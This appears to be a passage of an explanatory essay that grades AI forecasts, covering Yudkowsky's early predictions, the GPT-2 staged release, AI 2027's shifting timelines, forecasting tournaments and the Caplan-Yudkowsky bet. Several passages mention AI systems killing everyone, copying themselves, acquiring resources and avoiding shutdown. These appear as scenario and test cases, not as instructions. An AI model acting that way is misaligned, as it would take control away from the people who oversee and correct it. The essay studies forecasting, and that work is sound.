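Recht explains the successful forecasts by calling the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that they are based on what engineers and executives want to build, and that companies then spend trillions of dollars building it. This would make the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. But asking companies about their plans is a sensible way to forecast, and spending does not guarantee results. Most forecasters could read the same executives' speeches and still underestimated progress. The explanation also doesn't make AI any safer, and Recht himself finds the companies' aims frightening.

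### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky made some of the field's worst early forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. Around 2001, he thought his small institute could create an AI that would surpass people sometime between 2005 and 2020, most likely by about 2010.

He later told readers to treat anything he had written before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. In 2008 he published a series of essays about his mistakes. He thought his main mistake was believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. He had given up that belief years before his predicted dates arrived, so the missed dates did not cause his change of mind.

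This was a fuller retraction than Ehrlich ever made, but the early forecasts still belong in Yudkowsky's record. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2022 that people who defer to Yudkowsky about AI should take these forecasts into account. They show that he could be very confident and wrong about the speed of a technology. They deserve less weight because he was young when he made them and two decades have passed since.

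Yudkowsky's main warning now has no date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing. They point out that we know an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though we can't predict where each molecule will go. Ehrlich's defenders likewise called the crash certain and only its timing uncertain. The argument is sound for ice because people have watched it melt many times, but nobody has observed a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need evidence that such a machine would have harmful aims and could carry them out.

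Yudkowsky has occasionally given probabilities for nearer events. Before 2022 he put at least a 16 percent chance on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, said 8 percent. Both men thought it unlikely, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view of progress relative to Christiano's, but it does not test Yudkowsky's claim about extinction.

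### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any passage of text it was given. The company warned that people could use it to produce misleading news, spam and abuse cheaply, so at first it released only a small version. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI considered the program too dangerous to release.

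OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full version in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had reason to take the risk seriously, since readers in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave the full version's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But the feared flood of fake news did not come, and critics have cited the episode ever since as an example of hype. By 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, could train an equivalent program for $672.

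The staged release of GPT-2 probably does not explain the lack of harm, since two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full version in August 2019 and no wave of misuse followed. A better defence is that OpenAI described a possibility and admitted its uncertainty, so its warning was a much weaker claim than a prediction. Later, far more capable models did make fake text and spam easier to produce, but that does not show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

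OpenAI's false alarm delayed researchers' access to a text generator by nine months, whereas the Paddocks' advice could have ended food aid to India. OpenAI's mistake was fairly safe by comparison, though it gave people a reason to dismiss later warnings. Jack Clark, who helped run the release and later co-founded Anthropic, concluded in 2024 that it was unwise to design policy around one very confident picture of future risk.

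### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely tracked AI forecast, is a story in which a fictional company automates its own research and develops AI far beyond human ability during 2027. In one ending the AI kills everyone by mid-2030, and in the other the developers slow down in time. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before the story was published. He and his co-authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

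They considered 2027 the most likely single year, which is different from their median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Suppose the chance is 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in each of the next two years and smaller in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50 percent until 2030. Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median two months before publication, so he did not invent the distinction afterwards. But the title made the distinction easy to miss, and in November 2025 the group added a note to explain it.

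The table shows Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts over time for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
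|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025 the AI forecasts looked like Ehrlich's moving deadline, as the time left before Kokotajlo's median date grew from about three years to nearly five. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast date for full automation of coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project correctly objected that such articles compared an old most-likely year with a new median and treated 2027 as a confident prediction. But the medians had also moved later, by more than two years for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland, so the newspapers were right to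 report a delay.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to AI improving at coding faster than the group expected. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), from a forecasting company that had always expected later dates, describes the two men moving gradually towards its position in 2025 and abruptly back early the next year.

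In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that in 2027 a company would probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather fire its human researchers than give up the AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Revisions in both directions are a good sign. A forecaster who can tell that the next revision will be to a later date should choose that date now. Ehrlich kept postponing his deadlines, so a careful reader could have predicted the next postponement. In January 2026, a reader of Kokotajlo's forecasts could not have known whether his next revision would move the date earlier or later.

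### How the scenario compares with events

The AI Futures Project has scored *AI 2027* twice. In February, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. In August, the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The table also uses Todd's figures for 2026.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
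| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China combines its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
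| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | On course for about 6 hours |

The prediction in the last row missed by a wide margin, which the average speed hides. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, twenty times as long as the tasks AI was on course to complete. The prediction comes from a model published with the scenario, and its authors warn that task length becomes harder to measure as AI improves. The revenue prediction, by contrast, was too low.

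The scores also depend on which predictions the group counts. In August it dropped some of the older ones, including its prediction of mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of its clearest misses. Judging how well the scenario did requires counting every prediction that has come due, though there is a case for concentrating on recent evidence when estimating the current speed of progress.

The November revision relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, a level the scenario reached five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The forecasters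 acknowledged this and listed possible faults in the model.

This evidence is much less certain than a revenue figure. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and at the low end AI itself would contribute only about 1.2-fold. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In the same article they called for a pause or a much slower pace in AI development. Ehrlich admitted expressing more certainty than he felt to make people act, so readers have reason to watch for overstated certainty when forecasters are also advocates, though advocates can forecast well.

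### What the forecasting tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, runs the most careful independent studies. In a tournament held between June and October 2022, it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about nuclear war, disease, climate and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

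The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate, but both groups underestimated its progress. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Result achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
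| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One general improvement in AI would raise all four scores, so the four results are not independent. Their combined weight as evidence is closer to that of a single question, which would favour the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

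The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' results on those questions do not show that they are right about extinction. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, against 0.38 percent for the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki. A forecaster can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep control of the results. Someone whose low estimate assumed slow progress has more reason to reconsider, because that assumption has failed.

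### Why two camps barely moved

The institute then tried to bring opposing camps together. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried group were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks in 2023 reading, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

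The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. At the end, the worried group still thought the catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did.

Participants on both sides came to know their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also mostly agreed about the next few years. The sceptics thought that killing or disempowering everyone would require many unlikely steps, and that institutions would have time to react. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous by default, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who called it safe.

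One of the best tests they found was whether independent evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty, so even a clear result would leave most of the disagreement. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery.

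Such stubbornness is common but not universal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that speakers arguing about AI on a popular podcast differed mainly over causes and predictions, not values. Events could in principle settle such disputes, but the 2023 study suggests that few events before 2030 will.

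The probabilities people give can also depend on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier survey in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when the survey asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes giving a range instead of a single probability. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between one-sixth and two-thirds. The range shows how much is unknown, which a single probability would hide. The drawback is that a wide enough range can never be wrong.

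### The bet on the world surviving to 2030

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because he could not pay after the world ended. If it has not ended by the deadline, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

The terms look like even odds, but Yudkowsky also has the use of the money for 13 years. He breaks even when

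value of Caplan's $100 in 2030 = $200 × probability that the world survives.

If Yudkowsky could earn 2 percent a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129, and he would break even with a 35 percent chance of catastrophe. At 5.5 percent it would grow to about $200, and he would lose nothing even if catastrophe were impossible. The bet is partly a loan, so taking it did not commit him to believing there was a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. He said he was partly hoping to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

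Neither man has won yet, with three years left. If the world survives to 2030, that will count against anyone who gave it a 35 percent chance of ending by then, multiplying the odds on that view by 0.65. It will hardly count against the worried group's forecast in the 2023 study, because their 20 percent risk, if spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, would leave a 98 percent chance of reaching 2030 safely.

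### The population defences applied to AI

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland used a version of the scenario defence. He said that the authors had tried to choose the most likely course for the main events but had to fill in details that were each improbable. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the fictional AIs develop. The Ehrlichs could say the same about their imaginary wars, but in each case the main claim is still a forecast. The AI Futures Project did count the scenario's story about China as a miss, although it could have dismissed it as a detail.

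In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, now a prominent voice on AI risk, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists were still in demand in 2025, when Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He gave no new deadline in that reply. When Kokotajlo conceded in November 2025 that events were moving more slowly than his scenario, he gave a new date of "around 2030", which made the revised forecast testable, like the original.

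AI forecasters have less often claimed that their warnings averted a disaster, partly because few of the predicted disasters have come due. They may soon make that claim more often. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that its earlier material had implied otherwise. Stating the condition beforehand is fair, but if 2027 passes uneventfully, the group will need a clear way to show that a slowdown occurred and caused the delay. One *AI 2027* author has acknowledged that AI was less effective for propaganda than feared, and has not credited the warnings for this.

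The group was also tempted to change a measure after its biggest error, which concerned how many Americans would name AI or technology as the country's main problem. It said that AI did seem more prominent and wondered whether it should have chosen a different survey question. A different question may have been better, since few people name any technology as the top problem. However, the group kept the original question in the score and called the result its largest miss. It also admitted that a graph published with the scenario was wrong. On the faulty graph, AI's coding ability was advancing at 66 percent of the predicted pace, compared with 104 percent on a corrected one, so fixing the error also improved the forecast's score.

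### Keeping score before the deadline

The best AI forecasters keep much better records than the famine forecasters did. They publish probabilities, list the dates they previously predicted and explain why they revise their forecasts. In a typical example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raises his estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15 percent to just under 30, and says what surprised him. In 1975, the public had no comparable record of Ehrlich's forecasts.

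But only a minority of forecasters keep such records, and they mostly grade themselves. Yudkowsky's central warning has no date or schedule of intermediate results to grade. The tournaments are more independent, but they can score only forecasts about what has already happened, which so far means forecasts about AI's abilities and not about catastrophe.

Several dated forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", roughly a system as able as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 percent chance when it was published, and praised Anthropic for making a prediction but criticized it as too vague. The AI Futures Project's forecast for automated research can be proved wrong by the end of 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.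 If both forecasts come true, they will show that the forecasters understood the speed of AI progress, but not that AI is about to cause deaths.
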